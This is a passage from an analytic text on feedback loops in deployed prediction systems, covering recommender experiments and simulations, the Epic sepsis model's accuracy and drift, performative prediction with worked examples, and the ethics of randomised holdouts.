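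A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd astray*, tested to what extent false popularity can become real. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed visitors the false ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Music Lab participants could visit only once, could not discuss the songs, and had only 48 to choose from. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews.

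### Simulated recommenders

Chaney and colleagues added the learning algorithm but simulated the people. Each of the 100 users has a fixed true liking for every item and knows nearly all of it in advance. At each step, ten new items arrive, and every user picks the item with the highest known liking multiplied by the position factor above. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one, which ranks items by the user's true liking.

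The researchers measured how alike two users had become with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. Two people who have each consumed ten items and share five score 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers counted only the similarity above the level under ideal recommendations.

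When they trained each model once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing under all four types, and users did not like what they consumed correspondingly more. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whom the system had made most similar to their nearest neighbours. A plausible reason is that a compact model describes unusual tastes poorly.

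Chaney and colleagues kept people's tastes fixed throughout this simulation, so the result concerns only popularity and the narrowing of recorded choices. It is not evidence that recommenders change what people like.

Later work confirmed the main finding. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a software package for such simulations, reconstructed the study from its published description and ran each model 400 times instead of ten. The curves did not match exactly, but repeated training again produced much more excess similarity than a single round. An extension added creators who adjust their output to whatever users have just consumed. Each creator's output became less varied under every recommender, even the random one, so creators who follow their audience will specialise even without an algorithm that steers them. The popularity and social recommenders strengthened this effect.

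Whether a recommender narrows or widens what one person consumes is more disputed. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. A few months later, the same group qualified the claim about individual diversity in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). They started from real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, then simulated two further years with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list of 20 items rather than independently.

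Total demand on Amazon usually became more concentrated as adoption rose. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The increase slowed over time, which suggests that concentration levels off. On Last.fm the effect was small, and the top tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them.

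At any given adoption rate, individual users' consumption became less diverse over time. At the end of the two years, however, users with high adoption generally had more evenly spread consumption than users with low adoption, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon. The researchers conclude that this apparent gain in diversity is illusory.

That conclusion goes too far, because Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every adoption rate, including zero. Simulated people who ignored the recommender also narrowed their choices, probably because the model drew 40% of their independent options from their own past purchases and another 40% from current bestsellers. Recommendations therefore can't be blamed for a decline that occurs without them. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, and that comparison still favours the 2025 claim.

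A better reason for caution is how diversity is measured. The individual Gini coefficient covers only items the person has consumed, so someone who plays only two artists, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse. Under SpectralCF on Last.fm, the improvement came from users spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, with no real exploration.

### A YouTube experiment with nearly 9,000 people

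Two of the three researchers behind the 2017 simulation later helped test how recommendations affect real viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. In one version of the claim, the filter bubble, users mostly see content that agrees with what they already watch. In another, the rabbit hole, the content also becomes more extreme with each step.

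The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and suggestions taken from YouTube's own recommendations. After an opening video, participants chose the next one from four. The researchers randomized whether two or three of the four leaned the same way as the video just watched. In the three filter-bubble experiments, people watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions on the policy roughly a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

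The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Liu and colleagues calculate that people clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in which videos were recommended is enough to explain the change in viewing. Viewing time sometimes changed a great deal too. With slanted lists, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another.

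The slanted lists hardly changed people's opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect by assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions.

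### Why viewing changes more than opinion

Part of the explanation is that the recommendations changed little of what participants watched. They made at most four choices, and a shift of 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to about half a video. For liberals it was a quarter of a video. A recommender can influence opinion only by changing what people watch, and this change was small compared with everything they had already heard about guns or wages. Replacing the opening video had a larger effect. When the lists that followed were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one.

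Under both kinds of list, liberals and conservatives also favored their own side, picking its videos 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict. Viewers who avoid opposing arguments have little opportunity to be persuaded by them, whatever the list offers.

Some other experiments have had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Haroon and colleagues of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased the viewing of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes. They also cite experiments that did find harmful polarisation, and describe the experimental evidence as mixed.

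The YouTube result does not extend to months or years of exposure, or to a small group of unusually susceptible people. The experiment's recommendations ignored participants' viewing history, and the supply of videos was fixed, whereas real creators respond to what gets watched. Most importantly for a feedback loop, nobody retrained a model on the participants' choices, so the experiment measured how ranking affected viewing and how viewing affected opinion, but not how viewing affects later rankings.

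### Spotify and the choice of comparison

The same gap exists in a much larger experiment on a live platform. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed two weeks of 2019 in which Spotify recommended podcasts to 852,937 paying users who had never streamed one there. Some saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

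Holtz and colleagues found that personalised lists raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Among users who streamed at least one, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower with personalisation, while variety across the whole group was 6.0% higher. The researchers warn that the 11.5% figure is not a causal estimate, because personalisation changed who listened, making the listeners with and without it different kinds of people.

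These results reverse the pattern in the Amazon simulations, where each user's choices became more varied but users became more alike. The comparison group explains at least some of the contrast. Spotify's control users received the same ten popular shows as everyone else in their demographic group, so almost any personalised list would look varied by comparison. The simulations instead compared the recommender with users choosing independently. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which introducing a recommender reduced overall diversity but left individual diversity unchanged or higher. Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different algorithms, settings and measures. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a case in which a list based on recently viewed items reduced the overall diversity of sales without affecting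 individual diversity. A claim that recommenders reduce diversity therefore needs to specify whether it means individual or overall diversity, and what the recommender is being compared with.

Spotify computed its lists before the experiment and did not update them, and the shelf disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast. So here, too, the choices that the lists influenced never fed back into them. There was, however, some evidence that the lists affected what people streamed from other parts of the app. This could be an early sign of changed taste, or people may just have gone back to a show they had discovered on the shelf.

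Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, ran automated YouTube accounts that first imitated the histories of real users. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations quickly became more moderate too. A narrowed record on YouTube thus seems to be reversible if the user watches different videos. According to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users whose listening became more diverse over time also moved away from algorithmic recommendations. That study was observational, so it does not show whether leaving the recommendations broadened their listening or whether they left because they wanted broader listening.

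### Random exploration

The most direct way for a platform to collect the missing data is to reserve a small share of its showings for items picked at random, so that it can see how users respond to item B. Engineers call this exploration, as opposed to exploiting what the model already predicts.

Showing some items at random loses few clicks, but learning from the results is slow. If people click 10% of ordinary recommendations and 2% of random ones, making 1% of showings random loses 0.8% of clicks. A shop with 10 million showings a day would have 100,000 random ones, or one a day for each item in a catalogue of 100,000. It takes 3,800 showings of each item to tell a 10% click rate from a 12% one, so the comparison would take over ten years, and tastes would change long before then.

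Practical systems therefore give extra showings to items that might plausibly beat the leader, such as B, whose true rate could be as high as 20%, and stop once the data rule that out. This avoids most of the exploration but makes the probability of each showing harder to calculate, and the next remedy depends on that probability.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Inverse-propensity weighting, derived for crime records in the previous section, also works for clicks. If each showing had a 90% chance of going to A and a 10% chance of going to B, A's 90 clicks count as 100 and B's 12 count as 120, which puts B ahead. To correct for position, the shop also divides by the relative chance of a click in that place, for example 0.42 for third place.

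Weighting doesn't sacrifice clicks, but its estimates for rarely shown items are as noisy as those for rarely patrolled areas. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which brings back part of the original bias. They also have to estimate the position factor. The cleanest way is to swap items between positions at random. This is another form of exploration, but swapping neighbouring items on a page loses very few clicks.

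Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation and found that it could both raise users' enjoyment and reduce excess similarity. They called the test preliminary. They advised more firmly that platforms should at least record which recommender was running, along with what users did, because nobody can reconstruct the probabilities afterwards.

### Long-run holdout groups

Exploration and weighting correct the training data, but to measure how the loop affects people over a year, a platform needs a randomised holdout. This is a random group of users who receive no personalised recommendations for the whole year.

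That group gets worse recommendations. If the effect in the Spotify experiment had lasted, keeping 1% of such users on popularity lists would have reduced podcast streams by about 0.2%. Over a year, some people in the group will also quit the service, and those who remain will no longer be comparable with everyone else.

The recommender also affects a simple holdout group if the unpersonalised page shows bestsellers, because the sales figures include what the other 99% of customers bought under its influence. Music Lab avoided this by giving each world its own download counts. A platform could do the same by building the holdout's page only from the holdout's own purchases. It would then need a second group of equal size, with a personalised model trained only on that group's data. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the loop with the effect of having less data.

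Comparing two such groups could also show whether the recommender changed people's tastes or only narrowed the record of their choices. After a year, the platform could show both groups the same randomly chosen page for a week. If the groups' records differ but their choices from that page do not, the recommender has changed the data but not people's tastes.

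## Hospital risk scores and the patients they help to treat

A holdout group is much harder to justify in a hospital than on a music service, because its members would miss warnings about a life-threatening illness rather than some good recommendations. Medical predictions are also unusual because doctors try to prevent the deaths a model predicts. When they succeed, the record shows a survivor whom the model had marked as likely to die.

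The best-known failure of a hospital model began with drift rather than a feedback loop. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to over half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics work best when they start early, but early sepsis looks like many other conditions. Every 15 minutes the model turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score is above a threshold the hospital chooses.

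The requirement is that staff treat sepsis sooner than they otherwise would. The specification is to give high scores to patients whose records resemble those of sepsis patients in the training data. This depends on the environmental assumption that the same signs indicate sepsis in this hospital now as they did where and when the developers collected their data.

### The first version at Michigan

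Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

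This gap comes from how the two analyses defined sepsis and which scores they counted, not from drift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use if they already have. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use and removed scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

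A later study by Kamran and colleagues supports his point. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The assumption also failed across hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

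### Slow drift and COVID-19

Some deterioration over time is normal. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have among patients from 2008 to 2010.

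In spring 2020, a much larger change happened within a few weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after, they had only 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts (21%).

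The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%. Cancelled operations cannot explain the other 410 alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a different way.

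Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. Singh chaired the committee that made the decision. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) called the alerts spurious and wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. P(Y|X), as described in the first section, had changed because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus.

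That is plausible, but the alert counts do not prove it. If more patients are gravely ill, P(X) has changed, and an equally accurate model will raise more alerts. Over a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have pointed to people in real danger. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they add that even correct alerts might have been of little use because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Switching off the alerts was defensible whichever factor had changed, because the nurses could not keep up and the alerts prompted treatment with antibiotics, which don't work against viruses and which many of the patients did not need.

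The letter says that Michigan decommissioned the model, but the hospital later resumed using the first version for alerts until it adopted the second in November 2024.

### The current version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, a large set of decision trees that hospitals can fit to their own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

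Three evaluations from 2026 show a clear improvement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan, where the model was already raising alerts. In the other two evaluations, the model ran silently, meaning clinicians did not see its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Mass General Brigham in and around Boston, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the nearby Tufts hospitals. The last column below uses thresholds at which the model catches about 60% of sepsis cases.

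| Evaluation | Fitted to local patients? | Alerts shown? | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

In the four health systems, the first version had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Most alerts are still false, though, and these figures overstate the model's accuracy in practice because they use only each patient's highest score, while nurses get the alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

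Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. They found no loss of accuracy when they kept only predictions from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, and concluded that the second version does not share the first one's weakness. But the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate test order, which is often an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Some of the second version's best predictions therefore still come when doctors already suspect sepsis.

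Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and included no shock comparable to COVID-19. Fitting the model to recent local patients is a sensible precaution against drift. But all four systems in the larger study had used the first version's alerts before they fitted the second version to their own past records, so those records probably include patients whom doctors treated because of an alert.

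### How an alert changes the record

An alert can make a model look better than it is. Under the definition that all three evaluations used, a patient has sepsis if her organs are failing and doctors suspect an infection. A computer identifies suspected infections from doctors' orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert leads a cautious doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct.

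Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results. They note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts. This is only partly reassuring, because the earlier rates may have been inflated in the same way. Any inflation would also favor the new version in the comparison with the old one, which by then was running silently and could no longer create cases that confirmed its scores. The silent evaluations in Boston are more reassuring because they gave similar AUCs, so the inflation is unlikely to be large.

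If the model predicts death rather than a diagnosis, a useful alert has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 patients have the same dangerous combination of signs, and under usual care 40 of them would die. The model correctly gives each a risk of 40%. Doctors treat them early because of the alert, and only 20 die. When checked against the records, the model will appear to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

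Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how treatment affects measured accuracy. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, marked some of them as treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. The model's measured accuracy fell as they made treatment more common and more effective, although its predictions stayed the same. A hospital that relies on this measurement may abandon a model because its warnings led to effective treatment.

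The size of the effect depends on how many deaths the alerts prevent. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that combined 18 studies of mortality, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems than without them. Better care in general may account for some of that difference. If the figure is roughly right, the records of emergency departments with alerts already understate how dangerous signs of sepsis would be without the alerts.

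Retraining causes the more serious harm. In the new records, 20% of patients with the dangerous signs died, so a retrained model will give such patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, it will send none for the next 100 patients with these signs. Doctors will go back to usual care, and 40 of the 100 will die.

### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) examined how much accuracy models might lose in this way, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted whether a patient would die or suffer acute kidney injury within five days of admission.

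Vaid and colleagues used real patient records but simulated how clinicians responded to the predictions. They varied the share of alerts that clinicians acted on and the share of bad outcomes that this action prevented, then trained models on the altered records. To compare the models fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it caught 90% of the patients with the bad outcome (its sensitivity) and measured its specificity, the share of all other patients for whom it correctly raised no alarm. A loss of ten percentage points in specificity means 100 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients without the bad outcome.

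They studied three situations:

- **One model, retrained.** The hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once on the new records. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- **A new model after an old one.** The hospital first uses a model for kidney injury, then builds a mortality model from the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8% to 15%.
- **Two models at once.** The hospital uses both, and doctors who act on one change the outcomes that the other predicts. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

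The losses in the first situation occur because some patients with the worst signs who would have died now appear in the data as survivors. The retrained model therefore underestimates how dangerous those signs are, and its scores for very sick and moderately sick patients move closer together. To catch 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower the alarm threshold, which sets off alarms for many more patients who were never in danger.

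In the second situation, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the mortality records change even though no mortality model was in use. Vaid, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, calls the result a "model-eat-model world". This situation is harder to notice than the first, because the developers of the new model may not know that the old one influenced their data.

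As with the Oakland simulation of police patrols, the researchers built the effect into their simulation. The study shows what follows if doctors heed the alerts and their treatment works, but not how often either happens. Vaid and colleagues say that hospitals rarely know these rates in advance. The largest losses should occur where doctors respond most and treatment works best, so a weak or widely ignored model will do little damage to its own data. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data.

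The study concludes that no single updating method preserves accuracy everywhere. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, the researchers advise developers to simulate their updating plan separately for each hospital. This contradicts the usual advice to retrain on recent data when a model drifts. A hospital whose model is losing accuracy therefore needs to know why before it retrains.

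### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if deploying it changes the data that people later use to judge it, so those data follow the distribution D(θ) from the first section. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the error, or loss, of the model θ on a single case z. The **performative risk** is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

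PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is **performatively stable** if retraining on the data that results from its deployment gives the same model. These can be different models. To find an optimal model, developers need to know how the data would change under models they have never deployed. They can reach a stable one just by retraining repeatedly, if the process converges.

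Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε** is how strongly the data react to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far.
- **β** is how strongly the data affect training. If a data point changes by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
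- **γ** is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. If γ is small, the minimum is nearly flat and a small change in the data can move it a long way.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, and retraining converges to the same stable model wherever it starts. This condition holds when the world reacts only mildly to the model. If the factor is 1 or more, the theory does not guarantee convergence, and in some simple cases retraining never converges.

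An example with a single number shows how this works. Suppose a hospital has one group of similar patients, and the model consists of one predicted risk of death, θ. Without any prediction, 40% of the patients die. Doctors try harder the higher the prediction is, so the true risk is

risk = 0.4 − 0.5 × θ

Developers fit the first model to data from before deployment, and it predicts a risk of 0.4. Once doctors act on that prediction, the true risk falls to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the retrained model predicts 0.2. Doctors are then less alarmed, the risk rises to 0.3, and the next model predicts 0.3. The next two predictions are 0.25 and 0.275, and later ones settle near 0.267, where the prediction equals the resulting risk.

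If the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, its slope with respect to θ is 2θ − 2y. Both β and γ are 2, so γ/β = 1. Changing the prediction by one unit changes the risk by half a unit, so ε = 0.5 and the condition holds. The distance to 0.267 does halve each time. If doctors reacted twice as strongly, making the risk 0.4 − θ, then ε would be 1 and the predictions would alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever.

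The stable figure of 0.267 is accurate, because about 27 in 100 patients die while the hospital uses it, but it is misleading as an estimate of untreated risk, which is still 40%. If a doctor with one free intensive-care bed reads "27%" as the risk of leaving the patient on the ward, she will underestimate that risk by a third, and an ordinary accuracy check won't reveal her mistake.

The optimal prediction differs from the stable one. The performative risk in this example is 0.4 − 1.3θ + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.325. That prediction is too high, since only about 24% of patients die under it, but its average error is slightly lower than the stable prediction's (0.189 against 0.196) because fewer deaths make the outcomes easier to predict. A prediction of 0.6 would be even better for the patients, with only 10% dying, but its average error would be 0.34. Performative risk measures prediction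 error, so a hospital that minimises it does not necessarily minimise deaths.

Hospital alerts also fit poorly with the theory's assumption that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data, because an alert with a threshold is either on or off. In the earlier case with a threshold of 30%, a prediction of 40% triggers the alert, which brings the risk down to 20%. A prediction of 20% does not trigger it, so the risk goes back up to 40%. Retraining would cycle between the two predictions indefinitely. In a real hospital, patients and their doctors' responses vary, which smooths the jump but may not remove it.

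### When a bad prognosis leads to less treatment

In all the examples so far, doctors respond to a high risk by doing more. But sometimes they do less, to spare a dying patient a burdensome treatment that seems unlikely to help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse this case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 cancer patients, 100 with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. After six months, 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 of those with slow-growing tumours are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival of 40% and 70% for the two groups. The hospital then spares patients radiotherapy if their predicted survival is below 50%. But radiotherapy had been helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, and without it only 20 in 100 survive.

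The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65, when everyone received treatment, to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. A hospital that monitors only the AUC will see an improvement.

The mistake was to treat predicted survival *with* radiotherapy as evidence of whether radiotherapy helps. Patients who do poorly with the treatment might do even worse without it. Nobody could have checked this from the original records, because they included no untreated patients.

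A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual survival rates, would detect the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival and only 20% of patients survive. But if the developers treat this gap as drift and retrain the model, the new version will predict 20%. It will be accurate by every usual measure, and its prediction will seem an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

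Perdomo's convergence condition offers no protection here. Suppose doctors give up more readily the higher the predicted risk of death, so that

risk = 0.4 + 0.5 × θ

Retraining gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, and settles at 0.8. Because ε is still 0.5, the process converges as reliably as before, but this time it doubles the death rate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions match actual rates both before and after deployment, which hospitals usually welcome, is useless for improving the outcome it predicts. If 40% of patients with a given score died before deployment and 40% still die now, using the model has not changed the death rate in that group. Such a model may still be valuable if it spares patients an unpleasant treatment that made no difference to their survival. But a hospital that wants fewer deaths should expect a successful mortality model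 to become miscalibrated, and should check whether outcomes got better or worse rather than whether the predictions stayed correct.

### Recording and modelling treatment

The first step towards a remedy is to log how the model is used, which Vaid and colleagues conclude hospitals may have to do to keep prediction viable at all. A useful log contains each score, whether anyone saw it, and which treatments doctors had ordered by then. Without it, nobody can later tell which patients the model affected.

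However, a log cannot show why a doctor acted. If doctors treat 70 of 100 flagged patients but would have treated 50 of them without an alert, the model led to 20 additional treatments, and the log doesn't distinguish those 20 from the other 50.

Developers might instead add treatment to the model as an input so that it can estimate separate risks for treated and untreated patients. Ansari and colleagues explain why this often fails. Doctors treat the patients who worry them most, and their worry depends partly on things missing from the record, such as how a patient looks. Treated patients may therefore die more often than untreated ones with the same recorded signs, even if the treatment helps. A model fitted to such data will associate treatment with higher risk, so it will raise its prediction for treated patients even though the treatment has lowered their real risk.

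They propose separately estimating how much the model increases treatment and how much treatment changes the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Doctors treated 10% of all patients before the model arrived and now treat 14%, or 40 more. If treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 30 percentage points, those 40 treatments prevent 12 deaths. Adding these to the 28 deaths recorded among the 100 flagged patients gives 40, so the flagged patients' risk without the model was 40%, rather than the 28% in the records.

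If another 20 patients died without an alert, the model seems to have caught 28 of 48 deaths, or 58%. With the correction, it caught 40 of 60, or 67%. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected figures were close to the true accuracy, while the uncorrected figures were sometimes wrong by more than half.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the effect of treatment. If treatment lowers the risk by 15 points rather than 30, it prevents 6 deaths, and the corrected risk is 34%. Estimating the effect from records requires assuming that doctors had no unrecorded reason for choosing whom to treat, which cannot be tested with the records. The method also allows only one prediction per patient and assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the method does not yet apply to it.

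### Withholding alerts at random

A randomised holdout avoids these assumptions. The hospital computes a score for every patient but hides it for a few chosen at random. Because the choice is random, their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its scores. The hospital can also retrain the model on these patients' data, so that it doesn't learn from the effects of its own alerts.

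The ethical objection is that the hospital would knowingly withhold a warning that might save a life. Ansari and colleagues consider this most serious once alerts are part of normal care, because clinicians then rely on them and may pay less attention to a patient who doesn't trigger one. A similar problem arose in the 2026 validation of the Epic model at four health systems. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the model silently at the same time, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

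At the rate Tuttle and colleagues observed, the three Tufts hospitals would see about 5,000 sepsis cases a year, so a 5% holdout would contain about 250. If 14% of such patients die without alerts, and alerts cut deaths by 19%, as the review of emergency departments suggests, withholding alerts from them would lead to about seven more deaths a year.

Defenders of holdouts can answer that nobody knows whether these seven deaths would occur, because the 19% is an association. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with the Epic model, and it compared patients before and after the alerts began. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no additional patient survives. If the benefit is uncertain, withholding alerts from a random few is no less ethical than any other clinical trial. False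 alerts also cause harm through unnecessary antibiotics and wasted attention.

Patients without an alert still have doctors and nurses looking after them, but so did the patients without alerts in the 18 studies. The estimate of 19% already takes this care into account, so pointing to it is a less convincing reply.

Holdouts also protect later patients. Without one, a model retrained on distorted records might stop warning doctors about the patients whom early treatment had been saving. Everyone admitted afterwards would then risk going without a needed warning, whereas a holdout exposes only one patient in twenty to that risk. This argument is stronger the more often a hospital retrains its model.

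A hospital can monitor a model's accuracy with a small permanent holdout, but showing that alerts save lives requires a larger trial, preferably across many hospitals. With 250 sepsis cases in its holdout, a hospital could estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about six percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious decline. It would need more than five years of data to detect a 19% reduction in deaths with reasonable confidence.

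A hospital can get many of the benefits without taking alerts away from anyone. It can run a new model silently before launch while keeping the old alerts going, as the two Boston systems did. It has to repeat this for each new version, and the silent run cannot detect drift after launch. The hospital can also randomise the alert threshold within a narrow range, so that chance affects alerts only for patients with borderline scores. The value of an alert is most doubtful for these patients, and a doctor can defend either sending or withholding one.

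## Google Flu Trends: searches that stopped meaning what they had meant

Google launched Google Flu Trends (GFT) in 2008 to estimate from web searches how much flu there was in the United States, and closed it in 2015. GFT's estimates probably had little effect on who caught flu or went to a doctor. This makes it a simpler case than a sepsis alert, which can alter the patient records that hospitals later use to judge it. GFT's failures came mostly from drift, and one likely source of the drift was Google's own search engine, which collected the search data.

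The official flu figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each week, nearly 3,000 healthcare providers reported how many of their patients had a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness one to two weeks later, and Google wanted to estimate that percentage within about a day.

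### From 50 million searches to one percentage

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe building the system from weekly counts, starting in 2003, of the 50 million most common searches in the country. Because Google's traffic was growing, they divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. A program then tested each search separately in nine regions and ranked the searches by how closely they followed the CDC's percentages in weeks left out of the fitting. The team added up the top-ranked searches one at a time and found that the total followed the CDC's percentages best with 45 searches.

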